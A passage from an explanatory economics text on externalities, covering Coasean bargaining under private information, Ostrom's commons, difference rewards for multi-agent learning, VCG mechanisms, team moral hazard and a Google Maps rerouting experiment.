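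Field evidence is weaker because nobody can observe what the efficient outcome would have been. A deal that both sides accept presumably leaves them better off than no deal, but it may still miss most of the possible gain.

### When each side hides what it would accept

The factory and the laundry knew each other's figures. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that when two parties lack this information, bargaining generally cannot be fully efficient, even if bargaining costs nothing.

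Their model has a seller and a buyer, and it fits the confectioner's case if he holds the right to make noise and the doctor wants to buy silence. Suppose silence would cost the confectioner between 0 and 100 and is worth between 0 and 100 to the doctor, with every amount equally likely. Each man knows only his own figure. They both write down a price, and if the doctor's is higher than the confectioner's, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices.

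Neither has a reason to write down his true figure. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, the confectioner asks for two thirds of his cost plus 25, and the doctor offers two thirds of his value plus 8⅓. If silence costs the confectioner 40 and is worth 60 to the doctor, the confectioner asks for 51⅔ and the doctor offers 48⅓. The offer is too low, so the noise continues and they miss a joint gain of 20. They reach a deal only when the doctor's value exceeds the confectioner's cost by at least 25.

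Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure does better on average in this example than this one. It misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable and account for only 16 per cent of the possible gain. They also proved, more generally, that if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value in them has some chance of occurring, no procedure can produce every worthwhile deal so long as either side may refuse to take part and no outsider contributes money.

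The reason is that each side needs an incentive to be honest. The doctor has no motive to understate his value if he pays only what silence costs the confectioner, 40. The confectioner has no motive to overstate his cost if he receives what silence is worth to the doctor, 60. Someone else must then supply the difference of 20. The subsidy averages 16⅔ over all the possible figures, including those where no deal is worthwhile, and this equals the entire expected gain from bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough.

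The theorem has exceptions. A fixed price works if everyone knows that the buyer's value is above it and the seller's cost is below it. It can also work if only a few values are possible. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility also depends on people valuing money at a constant rate, however much they gain or lose. If people are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects what they will pay, two parties with private information can trade efficiently.

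Private information can make a corrective charge fail too. If only the laundry knows how large the harm is, a regulator setting the tax has to ask the laundry, which has an incentive to exaggerate to get a higher tax and cleaner air.

### One factory and four laundries

Suppose now that the smoke costs four laundries 1 each per unit instead of costing one laundry 4. If k of them join in a deal, they lose k per unit between them, so they pay the factory to cut its output by k. This costs the factory k²/2 in profit. If they pay it exactly that and split the payment equally, each member gains k/2, while each laundry outside the deal saves k and pays nothing.

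| Laundries in the deal | Units made | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.5 | 1 |

A laundry that leaves a deal of four raises its gain from 2 to 3, and one that leaves a deal of three raises it from 1.5 to 2. In a deal of two, neither laundry gains by leaving, so the factory makes 10 units and welfare is 30. The bargain has recovered 6 of the possible 8. With forty laundries, still only two would pay, by the same reasoning, and the factory would hardly cut its output.

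Deryugina and colleagues report a general proof by Ellingsen and Paltseva that coordination problems of this kind prevent full efficiency when there are more than two parties, although bargaining can still improve the outcome. For example, when several oil companies drill into the same underground pool, each has a reason to pump before the others do. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins found that groups of four or five companies could negotiate an agreement to manage the pool, groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and larger groups reached no agreement.

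Many victims can also bargain through one representative, such as a government. In the early 1970s a French potash mine was the largest single source of chloride in the Rhine, and the chloride damaged farming and drinking water in the Netherlands. In 1972 four governments agreed to compensate the mine for the profit it would lose by polluting less. France, which owned the mine, paid 30 per cent of the cost and the Netherlands, downstream, paid 34 per cent. Germany and Switzerland, whose own companies also put chloride in the river, paid the rest because they preferred this to making those companies clean up. The talks were so difficult that the Netherlands once recalled its ambassador from Paris.

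### When holding the right changes its value

The theorem also assumes that people would pay as much to avoid a harm as they would demand for accepting it. A firm that counts only profit may behave this way, but a family may not. Suppose a family next to the factory would pay at most 3 per unit to avoid the smoke but would demand 6 per unit to accept it. They settle on 9 units if the factory holds the right and 6 if the family does. Each outcome is efficient given who held the right at the start, so efficiency alone cannot determine which is better.

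Wealth can cause such a gap, since a poor family can offer no more than it has. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with proving that the outcome doesn't depend on the initial rights only if money has a constant value to each person, an assumption that Garratt and Pycia questioned. People may also become attached to what they already own, which economists call the *endowment effect*.

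### Bargainers who have to learn

So far each party has at least known its own figures. But a laundry may not know what smoke costs it until it has run for months at different levels of smoke. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) asked whether Coase's result still holds when neither side knows its own figures at the start.

They used a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model in which a player repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees a noisy reward. The upstream player's reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's reward depends on both players' actions. The *welfare regret* is the total welfare the two players lose over T rounds by not choosing the best pair of actions every time.

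Without payments, this regret grows in proportion to T whenever the upstream player learns its own best action and that action is not the best for both players. Better learning does not help, because the upstream player is still learning which action is best for itself.

With payments, the downstream player can offer a sum for a particular action. Scheid and colleagues designed a strategy for it, called BELGIC, that works in two phases:

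1. For each upstream action, find the smallest payment that will bring it about. The player holds an offer fixed for a batch of rounds and counts how often the other side takes it. If the answer is usually yes, it tries a lower offer in the next batch, and if usually no, a higher one.
2. Subtract these payments from its own rewards, and use an ordinary bandit algorithm to find which combination of actions leaves it with the most.

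If a laundry knew only that the right payment for cutting output to 8 was between 0 and 20, it would offer 10, then 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and approach a payment of 8. If the upstream party uses a common learning algorithm, welfare regret grows roughly as T to the power ¾, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round falls from 0.1 after 10,000 rounds to 0.01 after 100 million.

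Scheid and colleagues tested the strategy in a simulation with ten possible actions, and it moved the upstream firm towards the socially best one. The simulation ran for 5 million rounds, which would take two firms more than 13,000 years if they renegotiated every day, so the result is more useful for software than for factories.

The proof also assumes that the upstream player accepts good offers when it sees them. A shrewd factory owner would notice that every refusal brings a higher offer and would turn down 10 to get 15. The assumption about how the upstream player learns excludes such behaviour, which is much of what makes real bargaining difficult. Scheid and colleagues' method therefore deals with ignorance but not with strategic behaviour. They cite a study of Danish waterworks and farmers in which bargaining over water pollution failed, partly because of strategic behaviour and unequal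 information.

In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) extended the result to environments that change in response to the players' actions, as when pollution builds up. The payment must then cover what the agent would give up later as well as now, and the payer has to estimate it separately for every state of the environment. Helou proved that average welfare still approaches the optimum, provided the agent learns well and exploration returns to every state often enough. The second condition is strong. It fails if pollution permanently kills a lake, because nobody can then return to the healthy state to run another batch of offers.

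Helou's simulation did not test this mechanism. An agent moved along a line towards a goal and could go fast and pollute, go slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that cleaned up pollution. Without a subsidy, it nearly always went fast. A fixed subsidy for the detour reduced pollution and raised welfare. This is good evidence for subsidies, but little evidence that the payer could have learned the right one.

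### AI agents as bargainers

Technology seems more likely to help meet Coase's premise of low transaction costs than his other premises. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argued that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance at very low marginal cost. Because an agent's time costs little, it could start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead and keep many other negotiations open at the same time. If agents cut the cost of a deal between the factory and the laundry from 10 to 1, welfare would rise to 31 whichever of them held the right.

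Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine AI agents making bargains too small for people to bother with. Two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One gives way, and the other pays it in virtual currency, which the first can spend on a request that matters more to its own user. A robot might likewise pay another nearby to do a job for it.

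Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers every procedure that both sides are free to refuse, so it applies to software agents that keep their users' valuations private as much as to people. Bargaining faster does not reveal those valuations. An agent that could prove what a deal was worth to its user would avoid the problem of private valuations, but the user might prefer an agent that bluffs.

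Threats may also become cheaper to make. Coase saw that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd in order to be paid for reducing it, but he dismissed this as a manoeuvre before the agreement that would not affect the herd's final size. He was right about the final size, but the manoeuvre can still waste resources. Suppose the factory convinces the laundry that it will make 14 units if talks fail, although this would cut its own profit to 70. With an equal split of the gain, the factory now ends up with 79 instead of 76, so it would spend up to 3 on machinery it never means to use. Similarly, if assistants earn money by giving way, an assistant has a reason to bid for rooms its user doesn't want.

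Unequal bargaining power is another difficulty. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and they expect the gap to matter more as negotiations become more frequent. They suggest giving every user the same amount of virtual currency to bid for shared resources, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The aim is that nobody should prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They concede that equal budgets would not make agents equally good at bidding, and that the scheme would need something extra for people who have no agent or don't want one. The people who will live beside leaking waste in 150 years also have no agent to bid for them now.

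Making transactions easier can create new externalities. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, job applicants' agents write a tailored letter to every employer, so employers can no longer find the good candidates. Websites face a similar flood of visits from agents, and the internet company Cloudflare has introduced a feature that lets website owners charge for each visit. Shahidi and colleagues call the logic of this charge Pigouvian, but it is at least as close to Coase, since the website owner holds the right to refuse visits, sets the price and keeps the money.

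Both papers are mostly about what agents might do. Shahidi and colleagues say that the net effect on welfare is still an empirical question.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's fishers

Bargaining is hardest when every party both causes the harm and suffers from it, as on the lake where each boat reduces the catch of all the others. The biologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He argued that herders on a pasture open to all keep adding animals until they ruin the grazing, for the same reason that boats keep joining on the lake. He thought appeals to conscience would not help, because those who listened would lose out to those who didn't. He saw two remedies, private ownership and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as laws and taxes.

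The political scientist Elinor Ostrom accepted the logic but not the premise that users are trapped in it. She studied *common-pool resources*, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, where one person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. Hardin's herders never talk to each other or make a rule, though real herders often do. *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, a conference paper by Ostrom and two colleagues, points out that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised themselves, watched each other and punished those who broke their commitments, without relying on an outside authority.

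On the lake, ten boats that fish every day earn nothing. If their owners agree to fish on alternate days, five boats go out at a time, each makes 5, and every owner averages 2.5 a day. But an owner who sneaks out on a day off makes 4, so the agreement needs enforcement, and enforcement has its own free-rider problem. The extra boat costs each of the other five only 1. If chasing it away costs 2, no single owner will do it, although the five would together gain 3.

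With good rules, monitoring can take almost no extra effort. Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the inshore fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who used to fight over the best places. They listed fishing sites far enough apart that one net would not block another. Every September they drew lots for the sites, and each day every boat moved to the next one, so that all of them had a turn at the best. No official had to patrol the coast, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good site would be there to defend it, and the others would back him so that their own turns would be protected too.

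From many such cases Ostrom drew eight design principles that long-lasting systems tended to share.

| Principle | What it could mean on the lake |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of the boats that may fish |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Fewer fishing days when stocks are low |
| Users can help change the rules | Boat owners vote on the limit |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Owners check each other's days |
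| Penalties that start small and rise | A warning, then a fine, then a lost turn |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A meeting at the harbour |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | The government does not overrule the limit |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Each bay has its rules, and a council handles fish that move between bays |

Several of Ostrom's design principles address the problems that prevent Coasean bargains. Clear boundaries establish who holds the right and limit the number of parties, while inexpensive ways to settle disputes lower transaction costs. Ostrom compared systems that lasted with some that failed, but the rules were not assigned at random, so the comparison cannot establish that they made the systems last. Communities whose members already trusted each other may have found it easier both to write good rules and to sustain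 their fisheries.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effects of rules from those of a community's character. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports a series of experiments in which participants repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return fell as the group put more into it. As on the lake, participants who considered only their own earnings would put too much into the shared investment. The researchers measured efficiency as the share of the greatest possible gain from the shared resource that a group achieved. On the lake, seven boats earn 21 of a possible 25, an efficiency of 84 per cent.

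Groups that could neither talk nor punish did badly, as Hardin would have expected. Talking helped a great deal, even though the participants' promises were not binding. It helped less when each participant had more tokens to invest and so could gain more by cheating.

In other sessions, participants could pay a fee to fine each other but could not talk. They used the fines heavily, sometimes against people who had done nothing wrong. Over-investment fell somewhat, but the fees and fines cancelled out the gain. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines did best, coming close to the maximum and seldom having to punish anyone.

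The students were in small groups that could meet in one room, and the experimenters guaranteed that everyone saw the group's results and that every fine was paid. A fishing village has to arrange both itself. Still, the comparison between sessions is evidence against the view that agreements are worthless without an outside enforcer, and against giving people the power to punish before they have agreed on what to punish.

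## Redesigning the local objective so that it tracks the whole

Tolls, bargains and fines act on parties who already have goals, but someone who builds software agents can choose their goals. In the late 1990s David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, computer scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center, began to study which goals to give agents when many of them each learn from their own rewards and no central controller directs them. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they had in mind systems such as satellite constellations, planetary rovers and power grids. They pointed out that most sciences start from how the parts behave and work out what the whole will do, whereas a designer must start from what the whole should do and work out what goal each part should have.

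### Objectives that never conflict with the whole

Let z stand for the actions of all the parts together, G(z) for the global objective and gᵢ(z) for the local objective of part i. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, called a system *factored* if, for every part i and any two plans z and z′ that differ only in what part i does,

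gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′).

When one part alone changes its action, it gains if the whole gains and loses if the whole loses.

The objectives of the two departments that share a paint shop, 12x − x² and 12y − y², are not factored, because neither includes the overtime cost, xy. If both departments start at 4 batches and the first moves to 6, its own metric rises from 32 to 36 while the firm's total falls from 48 to 44.

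If each department is charged for all the overtime, the first department's objective becomes 12x − x² − xy, and the two settle at the firm's best plan of 4 batches each. Each must bear the full charge because when either department makes one more batch, that batch causes all of the extra overtime. Their metrics then add up to only 32, though the firm makes 48, because the accounts deduct the same overtime of 16 twice. An accountant would naturally charge each department half the overtime instead, which makes the two metrics add up exactly to the firm's total. But each department then chooses 4.8 batches and the firm makes 46.08, still short of 48.

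Wolpert and colleagues conclude that a factored system cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons, but it can still settle on an inferior outcome. Suppose two departments choose between an old file format and a new one, and the firm makes 8 if both use the old one, 10 if both use the new one and 5 if they differ. If both use the old format, neither will switch on its own, even if it cares only about the firm's total, because the total would fall from 8 to 5. Factored objectives ensure that no single part can improve an equilibrium by changing its action, but several parts changing at once might still improve it.

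### Why the global objective is hard to learn from

The simplest factored objective is the global objective, G. If every part receives G as its reward, the parts' interests can't conflict. Researchers call this a *team game*, and a company-wide bonus is a rough equivalent.

A part has difficulty learning which of its actions raise G because all the other parts are changing G too. Suppose 100 agents each choose between two actions, one of which adds 1 to G and the other nothing, and all start by choosing at random. One agent's choice changes G by 1, but the choices of the other 99 make G vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would need to try each action about 200 times before the difference stood out clearly from the noise. With 10,000 agents, it would need to try each about 20,000 times.

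Wolpert and colleagues measure this with *learnability*, which is how strongly a part's reward responds to a change in its own action, divided by how strongly it responds to changes in all the other parts' actions. In the example, the global reward has a learnability of about 0.1 with 100 agents and 0.01 with 10,000.

A purely selfish metric is often highly learnable. The purchasing department can see at once how a cheaper component changes the price per unit. But its metric isn't factored, and a designer wants both properties.

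### The difference reward

The *difference reward* takes the global objective and subtracts what it would be with one part's contribution removed:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z with part i's contribution removed).

Its inventors called it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The proof that it is factored takes two lines:

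1. If z and z′ differ only in what part i does, removing part i's contribution leaves the same plan in both cases, so the subtracted term is the same.
2. Therefore Dᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z′) = G(z) − G(z′), and the two differences always have the same sign.

For the same reason, the laundry's best proposal to the factory did not depend on who had the right to the air. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert state the general rule that a designer may subtract any term that depends only on the other parts' actions.

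The subtraction also removes much of the noise. In the example with 100 agents, the other 99 agents' contributions to G appear in both terms and cancel, so each agent receives exactly what its own action contributed and needs to try each action only once. In the paint shop, removing the first department's batches leaves 12y − y², so its difference reward is 12x − x² − xy, the objective with all the overtime charged to it. On the lake, the sixth boat's difference reward is its own 4 minus the 5 the others lose because of it, or −1, so it stays in harbour.

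The reward calculation holds the other parts' actions fixed, even if the resulting combination could never occur in practice, so the designer doesn't have to guess how the others would have behaved if the part had never existed. The designer does need to know the formula for G and which variables the part affects. That is easy in a paint shop whose overtime follows a known rule and much harder in a city.

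Subtracting a different term can also improve on the ordinary difference reward. Tumer and Wolpert tested a problem with 100 faulty measuring devices, in which an agent for each device decided whether to include it in a subset. The aim was for the subset's errors to cancel out when averaged. Agents that received the global objective had difficulty learning. The best results came from a variant called the *aristocrat utility*, which subtracts the average of G over all the actions the agent might have taken. With 1,000 devices, its error was up to twenty times smaller than that of a simple search that kept the best subset found so far. Under the ordinary difference reward, the extra devices improved results no more than they did under random choice. An objective can therefore be factored and easier to learn from than G but still work poorly at scale.

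### Seven nights at a bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested the theory on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur proposed in 1994. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth

x · e^(−x/6)

to the whole system. The value is low when the bar is empty, highest with 6 visitors, at about 2.21, and close to zero when it is packed. The global reward for a week is the sum over all seven nights.

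There are four times as many agents as it would take to put 6 on every night. The best plan is to put 6 on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which then produces almost nothing. This plan is worth about 13.24 by the formula, while an even spread of 24 agents a night is worth about 3.08.

Each agent estimated the reward for each night and updated that estimate after every visit. It usually chose the nights with the highest estimates but sometimes explored at random, less often as time went on. The researchers changed only the reward, not the learning method. The table gives their example from week 2,000.

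| Each agent's reward | Average world reward | Where the agents went |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 | Spread evenly over the week |
| The global reward | 6.01 | Not yet settled on the best plan |
| The difference reward | 13.05 | 6 on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh |

The rewards that did worst add up exactly to the global objective, since each night's value is divided among the agents who attended. This guarantees that any change that makes every agent better off also improves the whole. But agents don't change together, so local rewards have to be judged by what happens when one agent moves alone.

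Suppose the agents have found the best plan and one of the 132 considers moving to a night with 6 visitors. Its share there would be e^(−7/6), or about 0.31, compared with almost nothing where it is. So it moves, although the value of that night falls from 2.207 to 2.180. Others follow for the same reason until every night is equally crowded. Under the difference reward, the same move would earn the agent −0.027, so it stays.

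The global reward did badly at week 2,000 because its agents learned slowly. They did reach the optimum, but only after 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as agents with the difference reward took. In a second version, in which only one night had any value, they needed 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as agents with the difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues estimated the learnability of the difference reward at about 11 times that of the global reward. The difference reward also took less computation, because an agent had to know only the attendance on its own night instead of on all seven.

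The test was easy in some respects, because the agents met the same situation every week, their actions had no lasting effects, and the designers knew the formula for G, having written it. The researchers also report an earlier success in routing data through a computer network, where agents with redesigned objectives achieved better throughput than the usual shortest-path method, even though the agents had to predict delays that the shortest-path method received as data.

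The best plan leaves 132 customers in a bar too full for anyone to enjoy every week so that 36 others can have a good night. This would be an odd plan for real customers, but software agents lose nothing by being in the crowd.

### The same effect in three forms

The road toll, the difference reward and the economists' Clarke payment were invented for different purposes, but each makes a part of a system take account of its effect on the others. The Clarke payment is what the others could have achieved if the part did not exist, minus what they achieve under the chosen plan.

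We count the paint shop's overtime as a loss to the rest of the firm. The best plan is 4 batches from each department. The table shows what each method deducts from the first department's own earnings of 32.

| Method | How the deduction works | Total | For one more small amount, per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll | 4 per batch | 16 | 4 |
| Difference reward | The overtime, xy | 16 | 4 |
| Clarke payment | 36 − (32 − 16) | 20 | 4 |

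The last column matters for the department's decision, and it is the same for all three. The Clarke payment is 4 higher in total because it is calculated as if the others could change their plans in the first department's absence. The second department would then make 6 batches and earn 36. The difference reward is calculated without the first department's batches but with the second's kept at 4, which earns 32. The extra 4 does not depend on anything the first department does, so it does not change its best choice.

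The methods require different information. To set the toll, the firm must already know that the second department should make 4 batches. The difference reward uses the number the second department actually makes. The firm can calculate the Clarke payment from the departments' own reports, which makes it useful when nobody else knows their figures.

On Pigou's narrow road, a driver's difference reward is minus the sum of the driver's own travel time and the marginal-cost toll. A navigation app could therefore subtract the toll in its calculations without collecting any money.

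### When only the parts know what they want

Three departments, A, B and C, are considering a shared machine. After paying an equal share of its cost, A would gain 7, B would lose 3 and C would lose 2. The firm as a whole would gain 2, so it should buy the machine, but only the departments know these figures. If management simply asks, A will exaggerate its gain and the others will exaggerate their losses.

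A *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism* asks all parties how much they value each plan, chooses the plan with the highest reported total and charges each party its Clarke payment. William Vickrey's best-known version is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth 9 to one bidder and 7 to the next, the winner pays 7, which is what the runner-up loses by not getting it.

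| Department | True gain or loss | What the others would get without it | What the others get with the machine | Clarke payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0, because they would not buy | −5 | 5 |
| B | −3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A's report affects whether the purchase goes ahead, but not the 5 that A pays if it does. Since the purchase is worth 7 to A, it has no reason to misreport. If its true gain were only 4, exaggerating would mean paying 5 for something worth 4. B could stop the purchase by claiming a loss of 10, but it would then have to pay 5 to avoid a loss of 3. Each department does best by telling the truth, whatever the others report.

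Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, examined an earlier scheme by Theodore Groves that works the same way without the subtraction. If the project goes ahead, each person receives a subsidy equal to the total that everyone else reported, or pays that amount if the total is negative. In the example, A pays 5, B receives 5 and C receives 4, so each department ends up with 2, the firm's whole gain. The departments receive 4 more than they pay, and someone outside the group has to supply that 4. Groves's scheme gives each department the team-game reward in money, and the Clarke payment turns this into something close to a difference reward.

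Designers of software agents can usually do without a mechanism for eliciting honesty. Wolpert and Tumer give the reason: "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal." Designers need such a mechanism again when the agents serve owners whose preferences the designer doesn't know.

### Where the money has to go

If management splits A's payment of 5 equally between B and C, B gains by claiming a loss of 4 instead of 3. The machine still has the higher total, but A pays 6 and B receives 3 instead of 2.5. To keep the departments honest, management has to give the money to someone whose report does not affect the payment. The two prices that kept the doctor and the confectioner honest were also Clarke payments, but they left a deficit rather than a surplus.

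No other formula avoids this in general. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that Groves's family contains every mechanism that chooses the best plan and makes honest reporting each participant's best choice whatever the others do. Green and Laffont (1979) credit Leonid Hurwicz, Mark Walker and their own earlier work with proving that such mechanisms cannot also balance their budgets. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that in a broad class of problems, any mechanism that nobody can manipulate gives a wasteful outcome for virtually every set of preferences. The budget does sometimes balance when the choice is a simple yes or no. If all three departments wanted the machine, no single report would change the decision and nobody would pay anything.

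The waste matters most where there is no natural recipient for the money. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) give the example of airlines that share out take-off slots with no seller involved, and look for mechanisms that keep such payments small. One way to balance the budget is to ignore one party's preferences and give it the money. If the firm ignores C, A pays C 3 for overriding B. But if C's true loss is 6, the firm buys a machine that lowers its total by 2. In a large group, one party's preferences seldom change the decision, so this mistake is rarer.

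Collusion is a more practical threat. If B and C agree to claim losses of 10 each, the firm doesn't buy the machine. Neither of them pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have blocked the purchase. Green and Laffont warned that under Groves's scheme any two people could do very well by both announcing enormous valuations. They also noted that in a large group one report hardly ever changes the decision, so people have little reason to think carefully about what they report.

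Asking only a random sample of people helps with both problems and reduces the cost of the subsidies. Green and Laffont found that the best sample size grows roughly with the cube root of the population, even if all the subsidies count as waste. In one of their simulated cases, the best size was 238 people for a population of a million and 1,300 for a hundred million.

### Teams that share what they produce

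*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) found a similar obstacle when the hidden information is how hard people work. It studied groups in which everyone can see the total output but not who contributed what.

Suppose two partners each produce 12 for every unit of effort, and x units of effort cost the partner who supplies them x². Their combined surplus is highest when each supplies 6 units, which yields an output of 144 at a cost of 36 to each partner, a surplus of 72. If they split the output equally, each gets 6 for a unit of effort and supplies 3 units. Output is then 72 and the surplus 54. With ten partners, each would keep a tenth of what they added and supply 0.6 units.

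Holmström proved that no sharing rule, equal or otherwise, fixes the problem if the partners always divide exactly what they produce. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the argument. At the best plan, a partner who slacks off enough to reduce output by 1 saves about 1 in effort. To deter this, the partner's pay must fall by at least 1. Nobody can tell who slacked off, so everyone's pay must fall by that much. With n partners, total pay must therefore fall by at least n, but output has fallen by only 1, and if the partners share out all their output, total pay can fall only as much as output does.

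An outside owner can get the partners to work by paying each of them 50 if output reaches 144 and nothing otherwise. Each partner then gains 14 by working and at best nothing by slacking off, so 6 units of effort each is an equilibrium, and the owner keeps the remaining 44. Holmström thought this gave firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships.

Under this scheme, both partners staying idle is also an equilibrium, because one of them working alone would need 12 units of effort, costing 144, to earn 50. The owner would keep all the output if it came to 143, and so could gain by bribing one partner to fall just short. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that schemes that break the budget do not generally achieve the best effort when team members dislike risk. Such teams can sometimes achieve it with a balanced budget,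 through what he called a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low.

Charging each paint-shop department half of the overtime failed for the same reason as an equal split between partners. When the shares add up to the whole, each part is credited or charged with less than its full effect on it. This limit applies to money, which someone has to supply or absorb. A reward in a learning algorithm is only a number, so a designer can give all 168 agents in the bar the full global reward without needing 168 times the resources. The learning tax planner LOPT had less of this freedom because it penalised taxes and payments that didn't balance.

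### Rerouting drivers in ten cities

The operator of a navigation app can rewrite one line of its objective to count the delay each user causes others, but someone has to estimate that delay. The University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* describes a project to estimate it. If the estimates were right, sending each driver along the route with the lowest marginal cost would produce the best routes for the whole system. But it is hard to predict how one driver's choice affects congestion for others, in real time and with realistic traffic.

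An imperfect estimate may be good enough. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González simulated central routing that gave varying weight to the social good, and found that moderate weights already saved a significant amount of travel time. Pigou's two roads show why. If drivers count only half the delay they cause others, two thirds of them take the narrow road and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to about 46.7. The lowest possible average is 45, so counting half the delay achieves 89 per cent of the possible saving.

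Google has tested a crude version on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in ten large US cities, published in *Nature Cities*. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 stretches of road with recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. They then made the Google Maps algorithm penalise those stretches, as if they carried a toll, so that it preferred other routes with similar travel times on similar types of road.

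The researchers applied the change to a whole city at once and alternated it daily with ordinary routing for six months. Applying it to randomly chosen drivers would have hidden much of the effect, because the other drivers would also have benefited from the emptier roads. The change altered the recommended route for under 2 per cent of observed trips.

| Roads | Median change in speed | Other results |
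|---|---|---|
| Targeted stretches | Up about 2% | Fuel consumption rates down 0.5–1.0% |
| All affected stretches, including those that gained traffic | Up about 0.35% | Up 0.5% at the morning and afternoon peaks |

In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region. Those roads kept up higher average speeds even with more vehicles, as one would expect if delay rises steeply only when a road is nearly full.

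A 0.35 per cent increase in speed saves a driver about 4 seconds on a 20-minute trip made entirely on affected roads. New York's toll raised speeds in its zone by 11 per cent, but partly by getting cars off the road, while the app only rerouted them. The small effect fits Wu and colleagues' argument that guiding drivers can't do much about congestion when demand is high. But Google changed very few trips and used a fixed penalty instead of a live estimate of marginal delay, so a better version might achieve more.

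Google designed and ran the intervention and reported the results. It has an interest in showing that its app is good for cities, and no outside team could repeat the experiment without control of a similarly popular app. Alternating days makes it hard for weather or seasons to produce a false effect, but it measures only the initial response. If faster roads attracted new trips over months, part of the gain would disappear. Arora and Kreidieh write that the gains benefit all road users, but a median speed across road segments can't establish that, and they don't report how much longer the rerouted trips took.

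### Why a company would give up its users' seconds

Suppose half the drivers on Pigou's two roads use one app and the other half choose their own route. The table gives average travel times in minutes under three possible objectives for the app.

| The app's objective | Its users | Other drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route for each user | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Lowest average for its own users | 52.5 | 45 | 48.75 |
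| Lowest average for everyone | 60 | 30 | 45 |

The objective that is best for the city doesn't benefit the app's users. It sends all of them along the wide road and leaves the narrow one to people who don't use the app. The second objective does help the app's users, but it helps other drivers more, so each user can gain by deleting the app. The laundries outside the deal with the factory had the same advantage as drivers without the app.

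This conflict weakens as an app's share of the traffic grows. If everyone used the app, the last two objectives would be identical, because there would be no other drivers. With a tenth of the traffic, an app that minimised its own users' average time would save them only a minute and a half. A dominant company therefore has more reason to adopt such an objective than a small one, and competition between apps, which usually serves users well, discourages it here by dividing the traffic.

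Google's experiment used only alternatives with similar travel times, so users gave up little. Few would notice a minute's detour, and someone who loses a few seconds on one trip may gain them back on the next. The company might also value good relations with city governments or the chance to report lower emissions. For these reasons it would probably accept small detours more readily than large ones. A city that wanted the rest of the possible gain would have to pay for it or require it of every app at once, so that no company lost users by going first. According to Arora and Kreidieh, no leading navigation product yet optimises routes for the whole system.

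## Dividing a system and coordinating its parts

A designer who gives each part a new objective has to know how that part affects the others. This is easier when the parts have few effects on each other, which depends partly on where the designer draws the boundaries between them.

Suppose the manufacturer with the purchasing and assembly departments makes pumps and fans. It could reorganise into a pump division and a fan division, each buying its own components and assembling its own product. A division that bought the cheaper component would then pay for the rework itself, so it would choose the better one. But the two divisions would no longer buy components together. If the firm lost a bulk discount of 1 per unit as a result, the better component would cost 13, which is less than the 15 the firm paid before but more than the 12 it could pay with the discount.

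### Strong links inside, weak links between

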